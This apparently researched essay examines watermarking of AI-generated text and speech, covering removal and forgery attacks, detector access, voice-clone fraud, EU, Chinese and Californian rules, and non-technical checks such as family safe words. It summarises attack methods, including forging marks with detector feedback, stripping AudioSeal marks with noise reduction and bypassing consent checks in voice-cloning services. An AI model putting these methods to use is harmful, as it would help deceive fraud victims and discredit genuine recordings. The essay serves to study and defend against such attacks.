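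It is uncertain how well a watermark resists someone whose own model is weaker than the marked one but who can recognise good text. Zhang and colleagues' theorem implies that this person can eventually remove the watermark if both of its assumptions hold, but experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues suggest that this could take a lot of work. A watermark can therefore make removal hard, but removal never takes more work than producing equally good text or speech without the marked model.

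## Forged watermarks and access to the detector

Removing a watermark produces a negative result from the detector, which is weak evidence anyway. Forging one produces a positive result, which people are more likely to act on. Suppose an employee secretly records a director admitting that the Leeds plant will close. If somebody adds a voice generator's watermark to the recording before it spreads, the company can cite the detector's result to claim the recording is synthetic.

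In text, a forger could make it look as if a company's chatbot wrote a libel, or as if a student's essay came from a chatbot. CEPA, a think tank, gives the examples of an employer who decides that an employee did not write a report and a recruiter who discounts a cover letter. A missed watermark makes less difference, because much AI writing already goes undetected. CEPA cites University of Reading research in which 94% of exam answers written entirely by AI escaped detection.

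A stricter threshold doesn't prevent forgery, because it only reduces false positives that occur by chance. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, describe an attacker who releases large amounts of human writing with a forged watermark so that nobody trusts the detector any more. The provider would then be unable to defend itself by citing the watermark to show which texts are its own.

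### How a text gets a misleading mark

The easiest way to forge watermarked text is to take text that really is marked and change it or quote it out of context. For example, somebody could delete "not" from a sentence about a company's Leeds plant in a press release written by Claude. A better detector wouldn't help, because Claude did write nearly all the words. The company would have to produce the original release to show what had changed.

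Anthropic warns that copy-editing can also leave a watermark. Suppose a student writes an 800-token essay and asks a chatbot to improve it. The model copies 700 tokens and chooses each of the other 100 from several plausible options, as it might choose between "overcast", "grey" and "windy". With Gumbel-max sampling, the expected score is about 878, which is above the threshold of 867 for a 1% false positive rate. The detector would flag the essay more often than not, although the student wrote seven-eighths of it.

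Research reviewed by Luan and colleagues has shown that outsiders can infer some schemes' watermark patterns from many samples of output. They can then use those patterns, without starting from a marked passage, to produce text that the detector accepts. SynthID-Text's mean-score detector is weaker than its Bayesian one, which could also matter beyond Google because, according to Information Age, Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID.

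### Forged marks in speech

In *Limitations of watermarking AI-generated speech using AudioSeal* (2025), Faziludeen, Sankar and colleagues tried both to forge AudioSeal's mark and to hide it. They added marks made for one person's speech to genuine recordings of other people. At the default threshold, the detector flagged 22% of these recordings as marked. When the researchers could see the detector's scores while preparing the recordings, it flagged 60%.

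They also ran properly marked recordings through a common noise-reduction method, after which the detector missed 62% of them. These were recordings of real people, used in place of synthetic speech. Many of the weakened marks scored about the same as the forged ones, so no threshold could separate the two groups.

To estimate what this would mean for a social media platform, Faziludeen and colleagues calculated the equal error rate for different mixtures of recordings. At this rate, the share of synthetic recordings the detector misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. The rate was 18.8% for equal amounts of ordinary speech, marked speech, speech with weakened marks and speech with forged marks. It fell to 1.6% when ordinary speech made up 94% of the recordings and each of the other kinds 2%.

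The second figure is lower because ordinary speech is easy to classify. Only 32 of the 1,600 recordings (2%) were forgeries, so the detector could wrongly flag 1.6% of all genuine speech by flagging about three-quarters of the forgeries and nothing else. The sample was also small.

Faziludeen and colleagues estimate that someone who watches 81 videos a day on such a platform would get about one false warning a day and mistake about one deepfake a day for genuine speech. The first estimate follows from the 1.6% error rate, but the second is too high because only about three of the 81 videos would be synthetic. At that rate, the viewer would miss a deepfake roughly every 19 days.

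The forged recordings had a PESQ of about 3.4, while recordings with AudioSeal's normal mark scored 4.43 in tests by Wu, Huang and Toda. A careful listener might therefore notice something wrong, though the Cork study had no listening test. The experiment covered only one scheme, which is too little to support Faziludeen and colleagues' claim that their results cast doubt on speech watermarking in general, but it's a good reason to run the same test on other schemes, including SynthID.

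### Classifiers that mistake the mark for a fake

A watermark can also mislead classifiers that are meant to recognise synthetic speech by its sound. Many synthetic training examples now carry a watermark because generators such as Chatterbox add one by default, while genuine recordings usually have none. A classifier can therefore do well in training by detecting the watermark, without learning much about synthetic speech.

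Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, trained two copies of a classifier on the same speech. For one copy, they added Resemble AI's PerTh mark to every synthetic training clip. (Müller also works for Resemble AI.) They then tested both copies on about 71,000 other recordings:

| Error | Trained without marks | Trained on marked fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Missed synthetic speech that had no mark | 37% | 80% |
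| Flagged genuine speech that had a mark | 0.3% | 58% |

A developer could easily overlook the problem if the synthetic test clips also carried the mark. In that test, the copy trained on marked fakes had an equal error rate of 0.7%, compared with 10.7% for the other copy, because the test clips contained the same mark as the fakes in its training data.

Müller and Debus also tested a commercial classifier on 100 genuine English recordings. It wrongly flagged 4 of them as synthetic when they had no watermark, 13 with PerTh, 10 with SilentCipher, 7 with AudioSeal and none with WavMark. Chance could easily explain the difference between 4 and 7. The result for PerTh is more convincing because the vendor confirmed that the classifier's training data included a lot of speech with that mark. The classifier still caught nearly all synthetic speech after the mark was removed, presumably because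 it had learned other signs as well.

The remedy is to train the classifier on marked and unmarked copies of both genuine and synthetic speech, so that the mark no longer predicts whether a recording is synthetic. After Müller and Debus did this, adding PerTh to genuine recordings changed the false positive rate by less than one percentage point. They used the same mark in training and testing, so a developer may have to retrain the classifier when a new watermark comes into use. *The Impact of Audio Watermarking on Audio Anti-Spoofing Countermeasures* (2025) reports that watermarking consistently makes such classifiers less accurate, and more so as the share of marked audio grows.

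This would also complicate the idea of marking the daughter's videos so that investigators could trace a cloned voice back to them. A classifier that had learned to associate that mark with synthetic speech might classify her real videos as fake.

### Who can use the detector

A public detector would let any reporter check a press release, but it would also let people trying to remove or forge watermarks test their work as often as they liked. In the Cork study, access to the detector's scores nearly tripled the success rate of forgery. Luan and colleagues found a similar weakness in text. Using detailed feedback from the detector, but not the key, they forged 1,000 texts for each of three green-list schemes. The detector accepted all of the forgeries for two schemes and 90% for the third.

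A provider can make the detector's feedback less useful to attackers by limiting the number of queries, blocking long series of similar queries, or reporting only whether the detector found a mark. The last measure also hides the p-value from honest users.

If the detector is private, outsiders have to trust the provider. Fairoze and colleagues point out that someone who wants to know whether a chatbot wrote a summary of their medical records may not want to send it to the company that runs the chatbot. They add that if a court is deciding whether a company's model wrote something harmful, the company has an interest in the answer. Brookings, an American think tank, lists providing trusted and accessible detection services among the practical problems that watermarking policy has to solve.

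Companies that watermark text have mostly restricted access to their detectors. Anthropic's detector is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply, as can some businesses that have to check their own Claude output to comply with the AI Act. Anthropic plans to widen access over time. For now, a newspaper could apply, and so could a university that suspects a student of using Claude. The student probably couldn't, and would have to rely on the university to run the test and report the result fairly.

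OpenAI is giving researchers access to its detector first. According to 樊, expert organisations can also apply, and the detector doesn't identify the user or reveal their prompts. OpenAI researcher Weijie Su has said the textGrain algorithm will become open source but, as with Google's code, outsiders still couldn't check for the company's own mark without its key. Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people can't test for Claude's mark either.

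Sound is much easier to check. OpenAI lets anyone upload an audio file to its public tool, which recognises only content from OpenAI, and developers can build the same check into their own software. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone on October 7, 2026, after more than a year of limited testing. It checks photos, video and audio for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Apple is due to join them, but Simons doesn't mention text. If the father had a recording of the call, he could try both tools without anyone's permission.

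The law probably explains part of this difference. Luan and colleagues report that California requires large providers to offer a free public detection tool for images, video and audio, but not for text. The Cork results do not suggest that a public detector is safer for sound than for text.

### Marks that anyone can check

Most text watermarks use the same key to add the mark and to find it. If the provider published the key, anyone could check a text, but anyone could also forge the mark. Fairoze and colleagues avoid this by hiding a digital signature, like the one in signed metadata, in the choice of words. The software works as follows:

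1. The model writes an opening passage in the usual way. The software computes a hash of the passage and signs it with the private key, which produces a string of bits.
2. It adds extra bits for error correction and scrambles the string so that it looks random.
3. It hides one bit in each of the following blocks of a few tokens. Another hash converts every possible block into a 0 or a 1, and the software redraws each block until it gets the bit it needs. This takes two tries on average.

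If the next words are nearly certain, as with "Mathematica" after "Principia", redrawing them doesn't help. The software then leaves the wrong bit in place, and the error correction repairs it later if there aren't too many wrong bits. To check a text, a program hashes its opening, reads the bits from the blocks and tests the signature with the public key.

Fairoze and colleagues proved that a forger without the private key can produce a text that passes the detector only if it contains a long run of tokens copied from genuine marked output. They don't count such copying as forgery, so a human-written article with a long marked quotation would still pass. Deleting "not" from the signed part would normally break the signature, because every later block would start in the wrong place, but deleting it elsewhere in the document would leave the signature valid.

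The scheme also needs a lot of text. Luan and colleagues estimate that a signature takes about 1,000 tokens, five times the length of the 200-token press release. In their tests, the signature was detectable in 97.4% of unedited texts of that length, but replacing words with synonyms destroyed it. The model solved 1.4% of a set of school mathematics problems with the mark and 81% without it. The scheme has a proof that it preserves quality, but the proof assumes that the model has a real choice of words in every block, and in a calculation it often doesn't. Luan and colleagues were testing a rival to their own scheme, so other settings might give better results.

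### Checking a text without revealing it

VOW, the green-list scheme by Luan and colleagues, keeps the key secret but makes the provider prove that it used the key correctly. They designed it for organisations that want to check documents without showing them to the provider.

The provider first publishes a signed record that commits it to one key and one detection rule. To check a document, the organisation's software lists each distinct sequence of three consecutive tokens and converts it into a number. It disguises the numbers and sends them to the provider, which applies its key and returns the results with a proof that it used the key it committed to. The software then removes the disguise, works out which tokens are green and computes the p-value itself.

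For example, suppose a combination becomes the number 3 and the provider's key is 7. To disguise the 3, the organisation picks 5 at random and sends 3⁵, which is 243. The provider raises this to the seventh power and returns 3³⁵. The organisation takes the fifth root and gets 3⁷, or 2,187, which is what the provider would have computed from the original 3. With numbers this small, either side could work out the other's secret, but the real protocol uses a kind of arithmetic in which that isn't feasible.

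The provider learns how many combinations the document contains, and perhaps which customer sent them, but nothing about the words. The organisation can keep the exchange as evidence. A court with a copy of the text could then repeat the calculation without the key or the provider's help. The provider can refuse to run a check, but it can't pass off a false result as correct.

The privacy adds little overhead. For a 500-token text, the computation takes 62 milliseconds, excluding network delays, and the two sides exchange about 13.5 times as much data as the text contains. With the false positive rate set at 1 in 100,000, VOW flagged 6 of a million unmarked texts, fewer than the 10 or so expected.

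VOW works only with green lists, so Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral would need a different protocol for their marks. It also survives paraphrase no better than other schemes. A valid proof shows only that the text matches the key. The proof would still be valid if the key had leaked or the provider had used it on text from elsewhere.

The proof also doesn't prevent forgery with the detector's help. VOW was one of the two schemes for which all 1,000 forged texts passed. Its privacy makes forgery harder to police, because a provider that can't read the queries can't recognise a suspicious series of them. But the provider can still count queries. An honest check needs only one request, while each forged text took hundreds, so limiting requests per customer would slow forgers down without exposing anyone's documents.

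## Using watermarks against fake news and voice impersonation

A watermark protects someone from a fake only if the tool that made the fake adds a mark, the mark survives until the fake reaches its target, somebody checks for it, and the result changes what people do. The check is the least likely of these to happen, both for an invented news story and for a cloned voice on the phone.

### A fabricated news article

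Suppose someone betting that the company's share price will fall asks a chatbot for a 400-word news story saying that the Leeds plant will close next month. He publishes it on a website that looks like a local newspaper and posts the link on social media.

A fake news story will probably carry a watermark if its author uses Claude, but almost certainly won't if he runs an open-weight model on his own computer. Some professional propagandists have already switched to open-weight models. The security company Recorded Future has tracked a Russian network, CopyCop, that fills hundreds of imitation news sites with AI-written articles. In 2024, some of these articles still contained the operators' instructions to the model. By 2025, Recorded Future reported, the network was running its own uncensored versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta.

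Other influence operations still use commercial chatbots. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had shut down five covert operations that used its models, none of which seemed to have gained much of an audience by doing so. OpenAI didn't need a text watermark to do this because it could see what its own customers were doing.

A mark in the Leeds story would survive pasting into the website, though probably not translation or a thorough rewrite. But many people will see only a headline or a two-sentence post about it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which explains how companies can comply with the EU AI Act, doesn't require a watermark in text under 200 tokens, or about 150 words, so the story could spread widely in a form that never carried a mark.

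Ordinary readers can't check the full article either, because Claude's detector isn't public. A reporter whose newspaper had access could test the story, but a positive result would show only that Claude had probably written or reworked it. That wouldn't make the story fake, since genuine local newspapers use chatbots too. She needs to know whether the plant is closing, and the quickest way to find out is to ring the company.

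The watermark would be more useful for investigating a whole network. If 50 supposedly independent local papers published long articles with the same company's watermark, and also shared owners or web servers, the watermarks would add to the evidence that one group was producing them. They would not help with a network like CopyCop that runs its own models.

### A cloned voice on the telephone

The father's phone call resembles real cases. Arshad (2026) describes one in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*. Foran (2026) reports in *'It sounded like my brother'* that a woman in Ontario lost more than $12,000 to a caller she thought was her brother. Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Scams Drain Household Finances as Fraudsters Target Victims* (2026) reports that AI tools are making scams more convincing while older Americans' losses grow.

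It is hard to know how many of these calls involve cloning, because victims rarely have a recording and a frightened parent can mistake a stranger's sobbing for their child's. But voice cloning is good enough to fool people. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid reported in 2025 that listeners thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person about 80% of the time.

One of the best-documented cases came in January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, when thousands of voters received a call from a clone of President Biden's voice urging them not to vote. Pindrop, a company that detects synthetic speech, analysed a recording with a classifier and concluded that the caller had probably used ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning the call, and the US telecoms regulator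 fined him $6 million. Recordings were available because the call went to so many people, but a private call to one person is seldom recorded.

### Which voice generators mark their speech

Nobody seems to have published a full count of voice generators that add a watermark. Google, OpenAI, ElevenLabs and Resemble AI all mark at least some of their synthetic speech. Practice varies among smaller developers. *Alania-2* (2026) presents a Turkish voice-cloning system whose developers don't yet watermark its audio. They label every response as AI-generated, but the audio can be played without the label. *BanglaBox* (2026) describes a Bangla speech model that inherited Resemble AI's watermark from the open model it was built on. Watermarking by default can therefore spread to new languages without extra work, as long as nobody switches it off.

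A service can also try to stop people from cloning a voice without permission. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six companies (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) failed to take basic steps to prevent it. Investigators could clone a voice from existing audio by ticking a box or making a similar declaration that they had the right to do so, according to IT Brew (2025). Descript required a recorded consent statement, but investigators found this easy to get round. Alania-2 requires a live reading that matches the speaker for its more elaborate clones, but its instant clones have the same gap as the four companies' products because they need only the user's word.

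A consent check that requires a live reading would have prevented the caller from cloning the daughter's voice from her videos. A watermark doesn't prevent cloning, so it helps only if somebody checks the audio for it.

Of the six companies, only Resemble AI appears on the European Commission's list of providers that had signed the code of practice by November 18, 2026. The list shows that little of the voice-cloning industry has signed, but it is a poor guide to which tools are safe. A company can comply with the law without signing, and ElevenLabs marks its speech even though it hasn't signed.

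### How quickly the protection shrinks

The father has only a few minutes to record the call, guess which company's detector to use and upload the file, while someone who sounds like his daughter begs for money. The table starts with 10,000 scam calls that use cloned voices. All four rates are assumptions, and each applies only to the calls left after the previous step.

| What has to happen | Assumed rate | Calls left |
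|---|---|---|
| The voice generator marks its speech | 50% | 5,000 |
| Enough of the mark survives the call | 30% | 1,500 |
| Someone runs the right detector before the victim pays | 1% | 15 |
| The victim believes the result and doesn't pay | 80% | 12 |

The overall rate is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.0012, so the watermark prevents 12 of every 10,000 frauds. If every generator marked its speech, that number would rise to 24. If instead every mark survived the call, it would rise to 40. If instead the father's phone checked every call automatically, it would rise to 1,200. Under these assumptions, better watermarks would help much less than automatic checking.

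The rates also depend on one another. Once phones began checking for watermarks, callers would have a reason to choose generators that don't mark their speech, and the 50% rate would fall. Some callers would not bother to switch, but the check would find fewer marked calls as it became more successful.

Automatic checking would also produce false alarms. If a telephone company checked a million calls a day and 100 of them were scams with cloned voices, at the assumed rates it would detect about 15 of the scams. A false positive rate of 0.1% would add about 1,000 false alarms, and even a rate of 1 in 100,000 would add about 10.

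A warning that a caller's voice is synthetic can be useless even when it is correct, because legitimate calls, such as a dentist's automated reminder or a bank's voice assistant, may also carry a watermark. People who receive such warnings every week may learn to ignore them.

### Whether platforms and telephone networks check

Social media platforms could check every upload for watermarks, but their record with simpler signals is poor. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms with its Content Credentials intact. Only YouTube told viewers that it was synthetic, and they had to open the description to see this. The same month, the publication Indicator tested several large platforms with 516 AI-generated posts and found labels on only about 30%. Both tests used images or video, so they don't show how platforms would handle watermarked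 speech, but reading a signed credential is easier than detecting a watermark.

The EU's code does little to change this. It encourages platform companies to preserve metadata and providers to work with others on building detectors into "distribution and communication platforms", but requires neither. The European Commission's text uses the word "encouraged" only for voluntary measures.

In the United States, telephone networks use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to check the caller's number. The caller's phone company signs a statement about whether the caller is entitled to use that number, and the receiving company verifies the signature. This makes it harder for a stranger to fake the daughter's number, but it doesn't examine the voice, so a caller with a legitimate number of his own can pass the check while speaking in her cloned voice.

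A network would have to analyse the sound of private conversations to look for watermarks, which raises privacy problems. It couldn't analyse calls made through an app with end-to-end encryption, since only the two phones can decode the sound. A detector on the father's phone would avoid both problems, but putting a secret detector on millions of phones would give people who want to forge or remove marks a copy to study.

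The father's other difficulty is that he doesn't know which detector to use. The code requires providers to make their watermark detectors work together by February 2, 2027. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) sets out four ways to do this:

- a standard interface that sends a query to the right detector
- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use
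- a shared detector run by a group of providers
- another arrangement that works comparably well

A shared detector would be simplest for the father, because he would only have to upload the recording once. A signpost would help only if it survived the call along with the watermark.

### What labels do to belief

A platform that finds a mark still has to tell people about it, usually with a label. Research on labels gives reasons for caution.

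Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines can make other false headlines more believable, apparently because readers assume somebody has checked the rest. They call this the implied truth effect. In one of their experiments, people were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines when none had a warning. When some did, people were willing to share 16.1% of the false headlines with a warning but 36.2% of those without.

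If a platform labelled only the AI-written stories it could detect, readers might similarly conclude that a person had written everything else. The Leeds story from an unmarked model could then seem more credible because harmless articles carried labels. But Pennycook and colleagues tested warnings about false claims, so their percentages may not apply to labels that only say "AI-generated".

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that labeling headlines "AI-generated" made them seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or a model had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. The label therefore gives readers only slightly less trust in an invented report, and it also lowers their trust in a correct one that a journalist wrote with a chatbot's help.

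Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling policy arguments as AI-written made no significant difference to how persuasive they were, although nearly everyone believed the label. Their 1,601 American participants moved towards the argument's position by about 10 percentage points on average. It is reasonable to be persuaded despite the label, since a good argument is still good if a model wrote it. So labels may do little against propaganda that persuades by argument instead of invented facts.

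A phone call is different because the voice itself is the evidence. Once the father learns that the voice is synthetic, he knows nearly everything he needs, whereas a reader who learns that a model wrote the Leeds story still doesn't know whether the plant will close. A warning that reached the father in time, and that he trusted, would probably have a much larger effect than any of these labels.

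### The European rules

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, video or audio to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The requirement has applied since August 2, 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave systems already on the market until December 2 to comply. Cooley, a law firm, says the amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline.

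The rule covers providers outside the EU if people use the output inside it. It also covers small companies that build on someone else's model. Conventus Law explains that the duty depends on what a system does, not on its scale or what it is built on. A website that offers voice cloning based on an open model therefore has to mark the speech it generates. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) lists realistic speech in a specific person's voice among the outputs covered. It also lists exemptions for grammar correction, transcription and customised voices for people who need help to communicate. Computer code is also exempt, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, but summaries and translations are not.

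The law doesn't demand a perfect mark. Its four requirements apply as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art. The code interprets them roughly as follows:

- Effective: people can get a detection result and understand it.
- Reliable: the detector is accurate on unaltered content, and the provider knows how accuracy varies with length and subject.
- Robust: detection keeps working after the content has changed.
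- Interoperable: detection works across different companies' systems.

Because no single method currently meets all four requirements, signatories must normally use both signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer or a story on a web page, can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. A press release inside a PDF needs both. Under the code, companies may restrict their free-form text detectors to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, until the technology improves. According to Orrick, the code's robustness measure doesn't apply to systems that need only one layer of marking. The rules are therefore weakest for free-form text, where editing damages watermarks most.

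People and organisations that use AI professionally have a second set of duties. They must tell the audience when a recording is a deepfake, and they can't rely on the hidden mark for this. Under the code, audio-only deepfakes should begin with a short spoken disclaimer. Professional users must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it or it is under editorial control.

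These duties don't cover purely personal use. The European Commission gives the example of a private person who makes a deepfake and spreads it on social media. However, anyone who regularly earns money from an activity counts as a professional, so a full-time phone scammer would seem to have a legal duty to say at the start of each call that the voice is synthetic. The rule gives honest broadcasters and advertisers a clear standard, but it is unlikely to deter scammers, who are already breaking the law by committing fraud.

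Signing the code is voluntary. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July and 266 by November 18, of which 103 had signed the part for providers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the signatories. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese makers of open-weight models, are not on the list. Amazon is not on it either, although the law firm Chamberlain had counted it as a signatory. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate, and the European Commission says the authorities will assess these case by case.

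The code is less strict about open-weight models, encouraging their makers to build in a watermark but not requiring it. Signatories must forbid users to remove metadata, but those releasing systems under an open-source licence need only advise against it in the documentation. They must not offer tools designed to remove marks.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so a voice-cloning start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. National authorities do most of the enforcement. It is too early to judge how strictly they will apply the duty, which took effect only days ago for systems that were on the market before August.

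### China and California

China's rules, which took effect on September 1, 2025, go further in making platforms check for labels. They require both a noticeable label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. For sound, the noticeable label can be a spoken notice or a short-long, short-short rhythm of tones, which is Morse code for "AI". The rules encourage hidden watermarks but don't require them.

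Platforms have to look for the hidden label and tell users what they find. If the metadata marks a recording as made by a model, the platform must label it as AI-generated. If there is no metadata but the uploader admits using AI, the platform must label the recording as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither metadata nor an admission but the platform finds other signs of generation, it must label the recording as suspected. Using three labels is more honest than using a single badge, because users can see how strong the evidence is.

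The Chinese rules also have a gap, because a user who accepts responsibility for adding the noticeable label can ask the provider for output without it. The provider must keep a record of this for at least six months, which could help the police after a fraud, but the victim would hear no tones or spoken notice during the call.

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) covers images, video and audio from providers with more than a million monthly users. These providers must embed a hidden disclosure in the content that identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation, and must offer a free public detector. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The act would apply to a large voice generator but not to the chatbot that wrote the Leeds story.

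California's legislature moved the start of the act from January 1 to August 2, 2026, the same day as the European rules. The amendment also added duties for other companies. From January 2027, large platforms must detect standard provenance data and show it to users, and websites that host models for download may not knowingly offer generators that lack the required disclosures. From 2028, makers of cameras and recorders must let people add provenance data to genuine recordings. The rule for hosting websites is the most direct attempt in any of these laws to deal with unmarked open models, but it doesn't remove copies already downloaded.

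### What supporters and critics argue

Watermarks can be useful without catching every deceiver, because many people who misuse AI are careless and a default watermark takes effort to avoid. Someone who fills a website with unedited chatbot articles to earn advertising money may not bother to switch to a model without one. A search engine with access to the detector could then rank such sites lower. This use can tolerate more errors than accusing someone of fraud, because the consequences are much milder.

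Investigators can also use a mark to identify the company that generated a recording, and police can then ask that company for account and payment records. In the New Hampshire case, a watermark could have given stronger evidence than Pindrop's classifier of which service had produced the voice. The mark alone usually wouldn't identify the customer. Claude's, for example, contains no customer identity, according to InfoQ. The code requires providers to supply a signed, time-stamped record of a detection on request, which a reporter or police officer could keep as evidence.

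A third benefit is cleaner training data. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on other models' output gradually lose the rarer parts of human writing. Developers can leave out marked text if they can recognise it. False positives matter little here because wrongly discarding 1% of human-written pages does almost no harm, whereas wrongly accusing 1% of students would be a scandal. But each company can recognise only its own mark unless others share their detectors, and text from unmarked models will remain in the data.

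Critics reply that watermarking mostly burdens honest users. A student who asks a chatbot to improve her English may end up with a watermark in her essay, while someone who deliberately cheats can use an unmarked model. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* points out that a professor or hiring manager who acts on a result is unlikely to have read the provider's warnings about what it means. Forged watermarks add to the risk of misjudging someone.

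Ball (2026) raises a different objection in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*. A provider can fully comply with Article 50(2), yet a person who receives a marked picture from a friend learns nothing from the mark, because only a machine can read it. She calls this "Machine-Only Transparency". The objection is fair for text but weaker for speech, since anyone can use Google's and OpenAI's audio detectors, though someone still has to think to use them.

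The most basic criticism of watermarks is that they can't show that a statement is false. A company can use Claude to write an accurate notice about its plant, and a person can write a lie without AI. This rules out watermarks as a test for fake news, but it matters less for impersonation, where the deception is about who is speaking.

Watermarks are therefore useful for low-stakes filtering and for investigations after the event, as supporters argue. But critics are right that determined deceivers can evade them and that a detection alone doesn't justify punishing someone. Since watermarking adds almost nothing to the cost of generating text or speech, these uses may be enough to justify it, provided that schools, employers and platforms don't treat a detection as proof of wrongdoing.

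### Proving what is genuine

Honest people can watermark their own material to prove that it is genuine, rather than relying on watermarks in fakes. A newspaper has an incentive to do this because it wants readers to recognise its articles, while a deceiver wants to avoid a watermark.

The newspaper that the Leeds site imitates could sign its articles with Content Credentials, and the company could sign its press releases. The fake site couldn't produce the paper's signature, whichever model its owner used. Readers would still have to notice that the signature was missing, and many already fail to notice the wrong web address.

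Signing recorded speech is harder because compression changes the file. *MerkleSpeech* (2026) describes a scheme that splits speech into chunks and fingerprints how each chunk sounds. A Merkle tree combines the chunks' hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash remains, which the speaker signs. To check one chunk out of 1,024, a listener needs only that chunk's fingerprint, ten other hashes and the signature. A radio station could let people verify a ten-second quotation without the whole interview.

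A signed statement can still be wrong, because newspapers make mistakes. Signing could also harm people who have good reasons not to identify themselves. For example, an employee who secretly records a director admitting that the Leeds plant will close may not want a signature that leads back to her phone. If people came to distrust everything unsigned, the director could more easily dismiss her genuine recording.

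The father can best check whether a caller is his daughter by asking for a safe word, which needs no software. The voice expert in Arshad's article, a marketing professor, warns that a familiar voice lowers people's defences and recommends that families agree on such a word. If the family picks it at random from 2,000 common words, a caller who doesn't know it has a 1 in 2,000 chance of guessing it on the first try. The test works with any voice generator, over any telephone line, and takes seconds.

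The agreed word can fail if the daughter forgets it, or if the father believes a caller who claims to be too upset to remember it. He can also hang up and call her usual number, which requires no preparation. She may not answer, but that doesn't show she is in danger. Either method is far more likely to protect him than a watermark, because he has no time to look for one.
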